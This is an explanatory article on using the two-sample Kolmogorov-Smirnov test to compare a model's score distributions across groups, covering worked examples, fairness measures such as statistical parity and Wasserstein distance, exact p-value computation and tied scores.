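# Comparing a model's outputs across groups with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

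## What does the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compare?

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) tests whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. It finds the point where the two sets differ most and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Smirnov proposed it in 1939, and people who build or check machine-learning models now apply it to the models' outputs.

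Here, a model takes in a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and outputs a single number called a score, such as a predicted probability or a rating. An analyst collects scores for two groups of cases to find out whether the scores follow the same distribution in both. The groups may differ by demographic, time period, hospital or model version. The analyst should use held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to train, tune or adjust the model, or to choose the comparison.

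Fairness audits, model monitoring and customers' checks that a provider still serves the model it advertises all involve comparing sets of model outputs. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities and measured how far the predictions differed between communities of different predominant race. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated monitoring at four hospital sites and compared each new batch of a model's predicted probabilities with a reference set. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored each answer from a remote language model and from a trusted local copy, then ran the KS test on the two sets of scores as a baseline for their own test.

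### From scores to a single gap

The test works on cumulative distribution functions. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a population gives, for each value t, the share of that population with scores at or below t. It climbs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. Write F for the CDF of group A and G for the CDF of group B. The KS distance, D, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

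D = sup|F(t) − G(t)|

Here "sup", short for supremum, means the largest value that the gap reaches or approaches as t runs over all possible scores.

Nobody sees F and G themselves, only a sample from each group. The empirical CDF is the same share computed from a sample, so it is a staircase: with five scores, it rises by one fifth at each of them. Writing F̂ and Ĝ for the two staircases, the KS statistic is

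D̂ = sup|F̂(t) − Ĝ(t)|

and it serves as the sample's estimate of D. Both staircases are flat between neighbouring scores, so the gap can change only at a score that actually occurs. As Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values ...*, notes, the supremum is then a plain maximum, and a computer finds it by sorting the pooled scores and walking through them once.

Ten scores are enough to do it by hand. Suppose the model gives group A the scores 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.60, and group B the scores 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.83. In order, the running gap is:

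| Score t | Group | F̂(t): share of A at or below t | Ĝ(t): share of B at or below t | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.31 | A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.42 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.48 | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.71 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.83 | B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

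The largest gap, D̂, is 0.6. It occurs at 0.31, since three of the five A cases are at or below that value and none of the B cases are. The gap widens again at 0.48 and 0.60 but stays below 0.6.

In this example F̂ is never below Ĝ, so group A's score is no higher than the other group's at every quantile. An analyst who cared only about that direction could use a one-sided statistic, the largest value of F̂(t) − Ĝ(t), which ignores gaps the other way. This statistic is also 0.6 here, and the one for the opposite direction is 0. The usual two-sided D̂ is the larger of the two.

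D̂ runs from 0 to 1. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026), which uses the statistic to compare simulated flows, equates 0 with identical empirical CDFs and 1 with disjoint supports, which here has to mean that one sample lies entirely below the other. The two groups in the ten scores above share no values, but D̂ is only 0.6 because the groups interleave.

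### What the test makes of the gap

Two samples from the same population almost never produce identical staircases, so D̂ is usually above zero even when D is zero. The test has to distinguish this sampling noise from a real difference. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that both groups' scores follow the same distribution, or F = G.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. For the ten scores it is about 0.36, because 90 of the 252 possible orderings of five A's and five B's give a gap of 0.6 or more. With only five cases in each group, even a gap as large as 0.6 is weak evidence that the groups differ.

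Analysts usually fix a threshold in advance, most often 0.05, and report a difference when the p-value is at or below it. The false-positive rate is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. Dowd (2020), in *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, calls a test valid when this rate matches the threshold, so a 5% threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate. Power is how often the test detects a difference of a given size and shape when that difference exists. It depends on the number of cases and on what the difference looks like.

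*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for testing whether a diagnostic model relies on a patient's race or sex. It generates altered versions of an image in which only the sensitive attribute changes, then tests whether the model's predictions change too. On synthetic benchmarks, the whole procedure flagged 96.1% of the biased models, which is its power against the kind of bias built into them. It also flagged 22.0% of the fair models, which is a high false-positive rate by the usual 5% standard.

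Zhu and colleagues used the KS test on its own as a baseline in experiments with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. When they compared the model with itself running on a different type of graphics chip, the KS test reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. When they compared it with the versions served by two commercial providers, the KS test reported a difference in 42.6% and 53.0% of trials, and their own test did so in 96.2% and 98.8%. A KS test that finds no difference may therefore have missed one that another test would catch with the same number of queries.

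Given enough data, the KS test detects any difference between two CDFs, whatever its shape. Statisticians call such a test consistent. Hodges thought this breadth reduced its power to detect particular kinds of difference. His 1957 paper, *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, describes the test as "not very powerful against specific alternatives such as shift", where a shift means that one group's whole distribution has moved up or down without changing shape.

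### Only the order of the scores matters

Hodges pictures the statistic as a path on a grid. With all the scores sorted together, the path starts at the bottom left corner and moves one step right for each A and one step up for each B. The ten scores in the example come in the order A A A B B A B A B B, so the path ends at the top right corner of a five-by-five square. The path stays close to the diagonal when the two groups accumulate at about the same rate. D̂ measures the path's greatest distance from the diagonal, which in this example occurs after the first three steps, at the point three across and none up.

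D̂ depends only on the sequence of A's and B's, not on the scores themselves, which is why Hodges classes the test among rank-order tests. Raising the top B score from 0.83 to 0.99 would not change the sequence, so D̂ would stay the same.

Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores therefore leaves D̂ unchanged. For example, D̂ is the same whether a team stores a model's predicted probabilities or their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a common internal scale for classifiers). On the log-odds scale, the largest gap in the example occurs at about −0.80 instead of 0.31, but its size is still 0.6. The difference between the group means, by contrast, changes from 0.22 on the probability scale to about 1.06 on the log-odds scale, so an analyst would have to choose between them. D̂ is also the same whether the scores are probabilities of repayment or of default.

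But the rescaling has to keep distinct scores distinct. If the model's owner converts the scores to yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, four of the five A cases and two of the five B cases become "no", and the gap shrinks to 0.4.

D̂ depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be large even when the groups' scores are very close. If one group's five scores lie between 0.500 and 0.504 and the other's five lie between 0.505 and 0.509, D̂ is 1, its largest possible value, though for most purposes the model has treated the two groups identically. D̂ measures how well the scores separate the groups, not how many points apart the groups are. Finding that distance requires looking at the scores on their original scale.

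### Why not just compare the averages?

Comparing means is simpler than using the KS test, and it is also better at detecting a difference when one group's scores are the other's shifted up or down by a constant amount. In simulations with 50 cases per sample, Dowd found that the t-test, the standard test for a difference in means, was more powerful than the KS test against a pure shift between two normal distributions.

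Two groups can have the same mean score but different distributions. Suppose a model spreads group A's scores evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and group B's evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so comparing means shows no difference, but their CDFs differ. At a score of 0.4, the CDF is 0 for group A and 1/3 for group B. At 0.5 the curves cross, with half of each group below. At 0.6, the CDF is 1 for group A and 2/3 for group B. The KS distance is therefore 1/3, reached at both 0.4 and 0.6. If a lender approved everyone above 0.7, one in six people in group B would get a loan and nobody in group A would.

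Dowd describes comparing distributions like these, which have the same mean but differ in other ways, as both hard and important. Ma and colleagues use the KS test when a model's output is continuous and a paired t-test when it is yes-or-no. This makes sense because the share of yeses fully describes the distribution of a yes-or-no output.

KS is one of several ways to compare whole distributions. Earlier fairness research also measured differences in predictions between groups with the Mann-Whitney statistic and the Wasserstein distance, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The Mann-Whitney statistic measures how often a case from one group outscores a case from the other. In the lending example this happens exactly half the time, so the statistic would miss the difference in spread, just as the mean does. The Wasserstein distance is the area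 between the two CDFs. It is 0.1 in that example and, unlike D, is in the same units as the scores.

### Where the test comes from, and what it assumes

In 1933, Andrey Kolmogorov published the one-sample test, which checks whether a sample could have come from a distribution fully specified in advance. Smirnov replaced the specified distribution with a second sample. Hodges points out that Kolmogorov's test is a limiting case of Smirnov's, because as one sample grows without bound, its empirical CDF converges to the true CDF and the two-sample statistic becomes the one-sample statistic.

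You can compute D̂ for any two lists of numbers, but its textbook p-value is valid only under certain assumptions. Most of these are about how the data were produced, which you can't determine from the scores alone.

- The cases within each sample are independent draws from their group. Several scans from one patient would break this. So would a run of consecutive outputs that resemble one another, and Rafael-Palou and colleagues consider ideal independent data rare in live systems.
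- The two samples are independent of each other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Smirnov test* states both conditions together by requiring all the observations to be mutually independent. Scoring the same patients with an old and a new version of a model violates this one. Zhu and colleagues put the same 100 prompts to the remote model and to the local copy, which is probably part of why their KS baseline raised so few false alarms, 0.2% where the threshold allowed 5%.
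- The model was fixed before anyone saw the data. Feng and colleagues chose some of their model's settings partly because they gave a low KS distance in cross-validation, a procedure that tunes a model on rotating portions of its data. On the cases used for that choice, the distance would tend to look smaller than it really is. They measured the distances they report on the 20% of cases that they had set aside for testing.
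- The scores are continuous, so that no two cases get exactly the same score. Ratings from one to five violate this, as do probabilities rounded to two decimals. D̂ remains perfectly well defined for such scores, but the textbook p-value tends to come out too large.

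## What does a KS distance between demographic groups say about fairness?

Fairness researchers mostly use the KS statistic without a p-value, to measure how far a model is from statistical parity. A model satisfies statistical parity when its scores have the same distribution in every demographic group. Many papers call this condition demographic parity.

### How the KS distance became a fairness measure

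For a yes-or-no decision, statistical parity means that the same share of each group gets a yes. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, applied the idea to models that output a number. Lenders, employers and universities often use such models to estimate default risk, job success or first-year grades, and leave the final decision to a person. Agarwal and colleagues note that practitioners tend to resist tools that decide for them.

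Under their definition, a model satisfies statistical parity if its score is independent of a protected attribute such as race or sex. For scores between 0 and 1, this is the same as requiring

P(score ≥ z | group a) = P(score ≥ z)

for every group a and every value z. The left side is the share of group a that scores z or more, and the right side is the same share for the whole population. Real models rarely meet this exactly, so Agarwal and colleagues also give an approximate form:

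|P(score ≥ z | group a) − P(score ≥ z)| ≤ ε_a for every z

The model's builder chooses the tolerance ε_a for each group. Limiting the gap at every z limits the largest gap, which the paper identifies as the KS statistic.

This version compares each group with a population that includes the group itself, which makes the gap look smaller. If group A makes up a share π of the population and group B the rest, the population's CDF is πF + (1 − π)G, and group A's largest gap from it is (1 − π)D. With two groups of equal size, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a KS distance of 0.10 between them.

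Later papers usually compare the groups with each other. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) defines ε-statistical parity as a KS distance of at most ε between two groups. For more than two groups, *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie, 2024) uses the largest KS distance between any pair.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues still defined parity as a KS distance of zero and used the KS statistic to show how much disparity their method removes. They tested the method on the crime data and on a health survey of 12,766 people, where the groups were married or partnered people and everyone else. The statistic tends to exceed the true distance in small groups, so some of the disparity that remains after correction may be sampling noise.

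### The largest gap in selection rates

Suppose a decision-maker selects everyone who scores above a cut-off t. This selects a share 1 − F(t) of group A and a share 1 − G(t) of group B. The two selection rates differ by

|(1 − F(t)) − (1 − G(t))| = |F(t) − G(t)|

which is the vertical gap between the CDFs at t. D is therefore the largest difference in selection rate that any single cut-off can produce.

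In the ten-score example, D̂ was 0.6, and the gap reached that size at a score of 0.31. Selecting every score above 0.31 includes two of the five A cases (40%) and all five B cases (100%). Other cut-offs give smaller gaps. A cut-off of 0.42, for example, selects 40% of A and 60% of B.

If the KS distance D between two groups' scores is 0.05, their selection rates can't differ by more than five percentage points at any cut-off. This is useful because a model's builder often doesn't know which cut-off users will choose. Agarwal and colleagues use the same link between D and selection rates to train their models. They round the scores to a grid and treat each grid point as a separate yes-or-no classification with its own parity constraint.

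D limits the difference between two groups' selection rates, but not their ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A model with a D of 0.02 can fail this rule at a strict cut-off that selects 1% of group A and 3% of group B, because group A's rate is only a third of group B's. A cut-off that selects 50% and 60% passes, even though the gap is five times as large.

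D is also the largest possible gap between the groups' outcomes only if the decision rule has one cut-off. If a lender approves high scores, rejects low ones and sends those in between to a human reviewer, the groups' chances of review can differ by up to 2D, because the gaps at the two cut-offs can add up. In the previous section's example, group A's scores were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, group B's between 0.2 and 0.8, and D was 1/3. Reviewing everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 would include all of group A but only a third of group B, a gap of 2/3.

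### What D does not measure

The cut-off with the largest gap may be one that nobody uses. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, note that lending audits commonly look at approval and denial rates at the lender's actual cut-offs, while pay-gap rules in the EU and UK require medians and quartiles. They propose matching the groups' CDFs only at a chosen list of scores. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, propose matching them only above a threshold. In one of their examples, a hospital intensively monitors patients with a high predicted risk, so differences between groups among the low-risk patients do not change who gets monitored.

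Both papers are about building models, but an auditor can use the same idea by reporting the gap at the cut-off in use, or the largest gap at or above it. In the ten-score example, a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would report 40 percentage points instead of 60 either way, because no stricter cut-off gives a larger gap.

D is computed from scores and group labels, without data on what later happened to people, so it can't measure accuracy. A model could score group A accurately and give group B the same set of scores in random order, and D would be zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a second criterion, bounded group loss, which requires the average prediction error in every group to stay below a set level. They suggest it for services such as speech or face recognition, which should work well for everyone.

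A small D can also conflict with calibration when the groups' true rates differ. A model is calibrated within a group if 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The group's average score then equals its true rate. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score is also the selection rate averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. So if 10% of group A and 20% of group B default on their loans, the selection rates of a model calibrated for both groups differ by 0.10 on average over the cut-offs, and D, the largest difference, must be at least 0.10.

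#### Adjusting for differing inputs

D can also be large because the groups differ in the inputs the model uses. Suppose a hiring model uses only education. In both groups, its scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5 for applicants without a degree, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for those with one. If 30% of group A and 60% of group B have degrees, then 70% of A and 40% of B score 0.5 or less, and D is 0.3. D is zero if the groups are compared only among applicants with degrees, or only among those without.

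Splitting the data like this stops working when there are many inputs, because few people share the same values on all of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* presents CONDOR, a method for auditing rankings in this situation without access to the model's internals. It removes the parts of the ranking and the group label that the observed inputs can predict, then measures the association that remains. The adjustment can also reveal bias that the raw comparison misses. A model may look fair on average and still rank members of one group lower than equally qualified members of another.

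The result depends on which inputs the auditor adjusts for. If a model doesn't take the group label as an input, its other inputs determine the score, so adjusting for all of them leaves no association between score and group, even if one input is a postcode that mostly stands in for race. The auditor has to decide which inputs are legitimate grounds for a different score, because statistics can't determine which ones are. Education, for example, may be relevant to a job and still reflect unequal access to schools.

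### Should the distributions be equal?

Supporters of statistical parity can point to law and practice. For yes-or-no decisions, Agarwal and colleagues connect it with affirmative action and with the four-fifths rule. That rule is used against disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking procedure disadvantages a protected group. Another reason to support parity is distrust of the data. A credit model trained on a history of redlining, the refusal of loans to minority neighbourhoods, can deny loans to creditworthy applicants and still look accurate. Zhao notes that deleting the protected attribute is often not enough, because other inputs encode it. An auditor can also check parity without outcome data, before anyone knows who repaid.

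Critics reply that equal distributions of predictions reduce accuracy whenever the groups' true outcomes differ. Zhao proved that if a model satisfies parity, its prediction errors in the two groups must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance (explained below) between the groups' true outcomes. For mean absolute error, the sum must be at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes. This is because one shared distribution of predictions cannot be close to two outcome distributions that are far apart.

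Most of this error can fall on a small group without much effect on the overall error. Suppose the groups' average outcomes differ by 0.2 and one group makes up 10% of the population. A model that predicts perfectly for the majority must then have an average error of at least 0.2 for the minority, but that can add as little as 0.02 to the error for the whole population.

Critics also object to the effect on individuals. Feng and colleagues achieve parity by replacing each person's score with the score at the same within-group rank in a common distribution. When the aim is to minimise squared error, each common score is the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. In the ten-score example, the common scores would be 0.235, 0.335, 0.43, 0.595 and 0.715. D̂ falls to zero, but the A case rises from 0.31 to 0.43 while the B case drops from 0.42 to 0.335, which reverses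 their order. People who think the original scores were biased will see this as a correction, while people who trusted those scores will see it as a penalty for belonging to group B.

Narrowing the gap between two groups' CDFs can change individual predictions a lot. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, applied the method of Agarwal and colleagues to predictions of violent crime in US communities, with majority-white communities as one group and the rest as the other. The gap between the CDFs fell from 0.485 to 0.063. Predictions fell by 0.063 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but one community's fell by 0.722 and another's rose by 0.125. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that if the predictions were insurance prices, customers facing the largest increases would probably leave.

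The disagreement is largely about whether the recorded outcomes fairly reflect real differences between groups or are the product of past discrimination. In the first case, forcing the distributions to match makes the scores worse for at least one group. In the second, accuracy against the recorded outcomes is a poor guide, and Zhao's limit measures the accuracy lost by departing from a record that nobody should want to reproduce. D can be zero or large in either case.

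Many researchers accept a tolerance instead of requiring exact parity. In simulations, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) found in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that closing the last part of the gap reduces accuracy the most. In one simulation, halving the allowed distance removed almost half of the gap on test data and added only about a quarter as much squared error as aiming for exact parity. Agarwal and colleagues advise that a steep trade-off between parity and accuracy may point to a problem in the data, such as missing inputs or biased records, and that in some contexts the best intervention may not be technical.

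### D and the Wasserstein distance

Wang and colleagues set their tolerance on the Wasserstein distance instead of D. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the scores of one group to give them the same distribution as the other's. The basic version, W₁, has two equivalent formulas:

W₁ = ∫|F(t) − G(t)| dt = ∫₀¹|F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

The first integral is the area between the two CDFs. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes this area as a measure of demographic parity for scores between 0 and 1. In the second integral, F⁻¹(u) is the score at rank u in group A, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. W₁ is therefore also the average absolute difference in score between people at the same rank in their own groups.

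For scores between 0 and 1, the KS distance D is the largest gap in selection rate between two groups over all cut-offs, and the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average gap. One pair of groups can therefore have a larger D but a smaller W₁ than another pair.

In the previous section's example, group A's scores lie between 0.500 and 0.504 and group B's lie between 0.505 and 0.509, so D is 1. But each B score is only 0.005 above the A score at the same rank, so W₁ is 0.005.

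Suppose two large groups have matching scores except for 5% of each group, who score 0.05 in group A and 0.95 in group B. The CDFs are 0.05 apart for every cut-off from 0.05 up to 0.95, so D is 0.05. W₁ is 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045. This pair is far closer to parity than the pair with tightly packed scores when measured by D, but nine times as far from parity when measured by W₁.

| Pair of groups | D | W₁ |
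|---|---|---|
| Scores packed between 0.500 and 0.509 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Same scores, except for 5% at 0.05 in one group and 0.95 in the other | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| The ten-score example | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Same mean, different spread (0.4–0.6 and 0.2–0.8) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Which measure is better depends on how the score is used. When scores are tightly packed, D is more informative if a hard cut-off could fall among them. If the score sets a price or a credit limit, a difference of 0.005 hardly matters, and W₁ is more informative. For the groups that differ in only 5% of their members, W₁ reflects how far apart those members' scores are, while D would be the same even if they scored 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other.

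Unlike D, W₁ depends on the scale. In the ten-score example it equals the difference between the group means, so it changes as that difference does when the scores are converted to log-odds. Charpentier and colleagues give this dependence on scale as one reason to prefer constraints at chosen thresholds. They add that Wasserstein methods can be sensitive to outliers and that the results depend on the cost assigned to moving a score.

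Other versions of the Wasserstein distance summarize the rank-by-rank differences in different ways: W₂ is their root mean square, and W∞ is the largest. Wang and colleagues show that when a builder sets a limit on the distance between groups, the choice of version determines whose scores change. With two groups and squared error, a limit on W₂ shrinks the difference at every rank by the same factor, while a limit on W∞ trims only the differences that exceed it. In a simulation where the groups differed mainly at the top of the range, the W∞ rule left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

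#### How far each measure limits the other

Ye and colleagues proved that D and the Wasserstein distance limit each other. For W₁ and two groups, their result reduces to

W₁ / R ≤ D ≤ W₁ / L

where R is the distance from the lowest score in either group to the highest, and L is the total length of the score values over which the CDF gap is at its largest. The left side says that an average cannot exceed a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small D therefore guarantees a small W₁.

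The right side is much weaker. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two measures are "rather similar", but how similar depends on L. For the groups that differ in 5% of their members, L is 0.90 and the upper limit is 0.05, exactly D. For the tightly packed scores, L is 0.001 and the upper limit is 5, which is useless because D never exceeds 1. When the CDFs are smooth, the gap usually peaks at a single point, so L is zero and there is no upper limit. A different limit works better for continuous scores. If neither group's density exceeds C, the gap between the CDFs can change by at most C per unit of score. A gap that peaks at D therefore covers an area of at least D²/C, so D ≤ √(C·W₁). With a C of 2 and a W₁ of 0.01, D can be as large as 0.14.

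If a model's outputs are only 0 or 1, the gap between the two groups' CDFs is constant from 0 to 1, so the KS distance D and the Wasserstein distance W₁ both equal the difference in the groups' shares of 1s. Ye and colleagues prove this equivalence for the Wasserstein distance and ordinary demographic parity.

### Distances in a column of p-values

These relations help explain a puzzling table in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025). The thesis compares ethnic groups on four prediction tasks built from US census data: income, employment, travel time to work and change of address. For each of 36 comparisons, the table lists several measures of how far the predictions are from demographic parity, averaged over 100 random samples. One column is headed "KS(pvalue)".

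A p-value gets smaller as the evidence of a difference grows, but the values in the KS column are larger for groups that are further apart. On the income task, the Asian and Other groups are the furthest apart, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.256 and a KS value of 0.338. The Black and Mixed groups are the closest, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.023 and a KS value of 0.055.

The other numbers also fit KS distances. In eight of the nine employment rows, the KS and Wasserstein columns agree to within 0.001, as they would for yes-or-no predictions. In the ninth, the KS value is 0.0144 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.145, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. In every other row of the table, the KS value is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance, as it must be if the column holds D and the outputs lie between 0 and 1. The KS value of 0.338 has a standard deviation of 0.007 over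 the 100 samples, whereas p-values of that size would normally vary widely. The KS column almost certainly holds KS statistics under the wrong heading.

The thesis marks KS values below 0.05 as cases with no violation of demographic parity. This is reasonable for a distance, since the gap in selection rates is then below five percentage points at every cut-off. A reader who trusted the heading and took the values for p-values would draw the opposite conclusion. On the travel-time task, for example, the value for the White and Mixed groups is 0.016, so their selection rates differ by at most 1.6 points in the sample. A p-value of 0.016 would count as evidence of a difference at the usual 5% threshold.

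A small KS distance does not rule out other kinds of unequal treatment. In the table, the Black and Other groups have a KS value of only 0.036 on the employment task. The thesis also reports a classifier that guesses a person's group from how much each input contributed to their prediction. For this pair, the classifier scores 0.744, where 0.5 is chance. A model can favour a group through one input and disfavour it through another, so that the effects cancel in the final scores. But groups with different inputs can also have different contributions under a model that applies the same rule to everyone, so a high classifier score does not by itself establish discrimination.

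A distance cannot replace a p-value, because the same distance can have very different p-values depending on the number of cases. The D̂ of 0.6 in the ten-score example had a p-value of about 0.36, but with 50 cases in each group instead of five, the p-value would be below one in a million. A D̂ of 0.016, which few people would call unfair, has a p-value of about 0.01 with 20,000 people in each group.

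## How is the p-value computed, and what do tied scores change?

The p-value of 0.36 for the ten scores came from counting orderings of the labels A and B. This works because, if both groups' scores follow the same distribution, the labels carry no information about the scores, so every way of assigning them to the sorted scores is equally likely.

### Counting paths on a grid

Each way of handing out the labels is one of Hodges's paths across the five-by-five grid, with a step right for each A and a step up for each B. After i steps right and j steps up, the gap is |i/m − j/n|, where m and n are the sizes of groups A and B. A path gives a gap below D̂ if it stays within a corridor around the diagonal. Instead of listing the paths, a computer can count those that stay inside, one grid point at a time. Write N(i, j) for the number of paths that reach the point (i, j) without leaving the corridor:

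- N(i, j) = 0 if |i/m − j/n| ≥ D̂, because the point is outside the corridor.
- N(i, j) = 1 if the point is inside the corridor and i or j is 0, because only a straight line leads there.
- N(i, j) = N(i − 1, j) + N(i, j − 1) otherwise, because the last step came either from the left or from below.

The p-value is 1 − N(m, n) / C(m + n, m), where C(m + n, m) is the total number of paths. For the ten scores, the corridor contains the points where i and j differ by at most two:

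| | 0 A | 1 A | 2 A | 3 A | 4 A | 5 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 162 |
| **4 B** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| **3 B** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| **2 B** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **1 B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **0 B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 252 paths, 162 stay inside and 90 do not, so the p-value is 90/252, or 0.357. When the groups are the same size, a mirror-image argument gives the 90 more quickly. It shows that 45 paths reach a gap of 0.6 in A's direction and another 45 reach it in B's direction. No path of ten steps is long enough to do both, so the p-value is 2 × 45 / 252.

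This count depends only on m, n and D̂, not on the shape of the score distribution, so one table of p-values works for every model whose scores have no ties.

The counts grow very quickly. With 1,000 cases in each group there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ paths, far beyond the largest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Programs can rescale the counts, but a second problem remains. If the p-value is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶, the share of paths inside the corridor rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting it from 1 leaves nothing. Viehmann avoids both problems by tracking Q(i, j), the proportion of paths to each point that have left the corridor. Q is 1 outside the corridor and 0 on the edges inside it, and elsewhere

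Q(i, j) = i/(i + j) × Q(i − 1, j) + j/(i + j) × Q(i, j − 1)

The weights are the shares of paths that arrive from the left and from below. In the example, four paths lead to the point (3, 1), and only the one through (3, 0) has left the corridor. The rule gives 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, which is the correct share. Every step is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so rounding errors stay small. The final value, Q(m, n), is the p-value. In Viehmann's plain implementation, this method took about four times as long as counting paths.

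### The large-sample formula

Smirnov's formula replaces the counting when both groups are large. First rescale the statistic to x = √(mn/(m + n)) × D̂. The p-value is then approximately

2 × (e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

For the ten scores, x is 0.949 and the formula gives a p-value of 0.33, while the exact value is 0.357. That is close for such small groups, but Hodges called the approximation "highly inaccurate" after checking it for one group of 12 and another of 13 to 18. Exact counts for groups of that size were hard work in 1957, but a computer can now do them immediately.

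All but the first term are tiny when x is above 1. Setting the first term equal to the threshold α and solving for D̂ gives the critical value, the smallest gap that the test reports as a difference:

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((m + n)/(mn))

The first factor is 1.358 at a 5% threshold and 1.628 at a 1% threshold. At 5%, the critical value is 0.192 with 100 cases in each group and 0.061 with 1,000 in each.

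### What happens when scores tie

Both the path count and Smirnov's formula assume that no two cases have the same score. Rounded probabilities and ratings break this assumption, and so does a classifier that gives many cases a score of exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose the model's owner converts the ten scores to ratings: 1 for a score up to 0.2, 2 for a score above 0.2 and up to 0.4, and so on. Group A's ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and group B's are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The largest gap between the empirical CDFs falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

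The gap shrinks because the empirical CDFs cross each block of tied scores in a single jump. Four cases have a rating of 3, two from each group. The path goes from three A's and one B before them to five A's and three B's after them. If both A's came first, the path would pass through five A's and one B, a gap of 0.8. But the data do not order the four cases, so the test does not include that point.

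One might break the ties at random by adding a tiny amount of noise to each score. The same ten ratings could then give a gap of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with p-values of 0.87, 0.36 and 0.08. According to Apache Commons' *Reimplement the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, a request to rewrite part of a Java statistics library, the library's older code did this without giving the user a choice, and the noise could reorder scores that had not been tied. The request suggests also computing the most extreme gap that any tie-breaking could produce, which is 0.8 here. If that gap equals D̂, the ties make no difference.

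#### Conditioning on the pooled scores

A better repair is to keep the ties and change where the path's gap counts. The analyst still pools the scores from both groups, holds them fixed and considers every way of reassigning the group labels. The only change is that the gap counts only at the end of each block of tied scores, as it does in the real data. In the recurrence, a point outside the corridor gets a zero only if i + j is a position where a block ends.

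For the ten ratings, the blocks end after 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10 cases. A relabelling keeps the gap below 0.4 only if the first four cases include two A's, the next four include two A's and the last two include one. There are 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 such relabellings, so the other 180 of the 252 have a gap of at least 0.4. The p-value is 180/252 = 0.714. Ignoring ties would give 0.873.

Ignoring ties gives an exact p-value at least as large as the corrected one. The uncorrected count checks the gap after every case, so it includes every relabelling that the corrected count includes, plus those whose gap is large only in the middle of a tied block. Ignoring ties can therefore make the exact test miss real differences, but it doesn't add false alarms.

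Jia (2025), in *On the Goodness-of-fit Testing ...*, works through a case with three scores (10, 30, 30) against four (30, 40, 40, 50), where D̂ is 0.75. The 35 relabellings produce only 11 different pairs of samples, because swapping two tied cases leaves both samples the same, but each relabelling still counts once. Five of the 35 give a value of at least 0.75, so the p-value is 5/35, or 0.143. Ignoring the ties would give 8/35, or 0.229.

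When there are too many relabellings to count, a program can shuffle the labels a few thousand times and use the share of shuffles that reach D̂ as the p-value. Both methods are permutation tests, and their p-values are valid with or without ties, provided that the cases are interchangeable. Several scans from one patient are not interchangeable cases.

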